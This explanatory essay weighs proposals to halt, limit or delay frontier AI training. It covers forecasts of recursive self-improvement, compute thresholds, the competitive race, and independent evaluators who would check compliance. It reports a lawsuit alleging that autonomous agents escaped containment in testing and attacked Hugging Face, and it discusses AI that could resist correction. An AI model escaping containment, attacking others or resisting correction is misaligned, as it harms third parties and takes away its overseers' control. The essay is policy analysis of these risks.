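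Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, on a naive extrapolation from METR's finding at Anthropic. He expects that at such a speed it would probably kill everyone, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck. If he is even partly right, halting unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than losing control, because a halt would only delay the benefits, while developers who lost control of an AI that could resist correction might not get a second attempt.

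Smaller losses of control have already occurred. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. According to the state, hundreds of agents escaped containment in July and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. These are claims in a lawsuit, and OpenAI did regain control, but they make it easier to believe that a developer could lose control of a system far stronger than this year's.

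Of all the answers, only a halt to research would prevent a burst of rapid progress. A halt to large training runs would still allow small experiments, and a good idea can first show up in a small model.

Enforcing either kind of halt becomes harder as better methods reduce the computation that training needs. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, while a run of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900. Inspectors could find the larger cluster more easily, and far fewer organisations could afford it. For this reason, backslashN thinks McCandlish's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips. The AI Futures Project assumed in Plan A, its preferred deal, that developers could safely publish new algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them.

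Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that delay also harms people, and he has a personal reason to think so because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### The case for no limits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some basis, because a large company can absorb the cost of risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A limit near today's frontier could also help the companies already there keep their customers, since nobody would be allowed to build something better.

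Critics who want more regulation share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. But he considers an unregulated race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", so he sees the companies' self-interest as a reason for someone else to write the rules. Some of Anthropic's requests are also hard to explain by self-interest. McCandlish expects the lower computing threshold to affect his company more than most others, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

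A better argument against limits is that rivals would not stop. An agreement among American companies would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and Lifland says the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he wants. If a rival is six months behind and developers hold at a limit for nine months, the rival can finish three months ahead. A burst would make this worse, since the rival might find the same methods or steal them. Amodei makes a similar argument against a pause, but he thinks the United States can still take moderate precautions if it keeps its export controls on advanced chips.

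Strong models are also useful for defence, as Pachocki acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* in September, before he proposed any limits. If an attacker has a model that can find unknown flaws in a bank's software, the bank needs one at least as good to find and fix them first. A limit that only careful developers obeyed would mainly hold back defenders, rather than holding back both sides as it would if all developers obeyed it.

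Waiting periods have an advantage over limits on training, provided the developer can keep the stronger model secure and under control. Amodei's waiting period would forbid only using the model to improve later AI, so the developer could still build it and let defenders use it from the start. A loss limit would prevent the developer from building it.

Opponents of all limits have less to offer if AI suddenly finds much better training methods. They would let each company decide how fast to use those methods, under pressure from competitors making the same decision. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, although the company supports rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the industry on safety, and that its example pushes others to do both. Staying ahead to set good standards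 also leaves every company less time to meet them.

### What developers have agreed, and who could check

By early December 2026 no developer had agreed to stop at any particular loss or capability score. Anthropic had discussed the pace of frontier development with OpenAI, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that developers had also agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to establish safety standards and best practices. Neither the talks nor the Accord set a limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed training run are its own decisions, and it can reverse them.

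The firmest shared commitment is to admit independent evaluators. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let them work inside the company with access much like that of employees, including to unreleased models. Anthropic has begun to do this and plans to bring in several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Embedded evaluators are the most plausible people to check a loss limit, because they could hold the secret test text that a fair comparison would need. To know that the company had shown them every model, they would also need records of how it used its chips, much like the logs Dean and Larsen propose for a different purpose. So even a limit based purely on loss would require some accounting of computing power.

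METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. Redaction would matter less for an agreed limit than it did for METR's estimate of research speed, because the public would need to know only whether a company was above or below the limit. An evaluator could report that without revealing how the company trained its models.

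An evaluator who found a violation would still have no power to stop the run. Amodei would give that power to the government, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have it, but he expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of assessing risk is immature.

No comparable arrangement exists between countries. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. A hotline lets one government tell the other about an accident, but it doesn't let either inspect the other's training runs.
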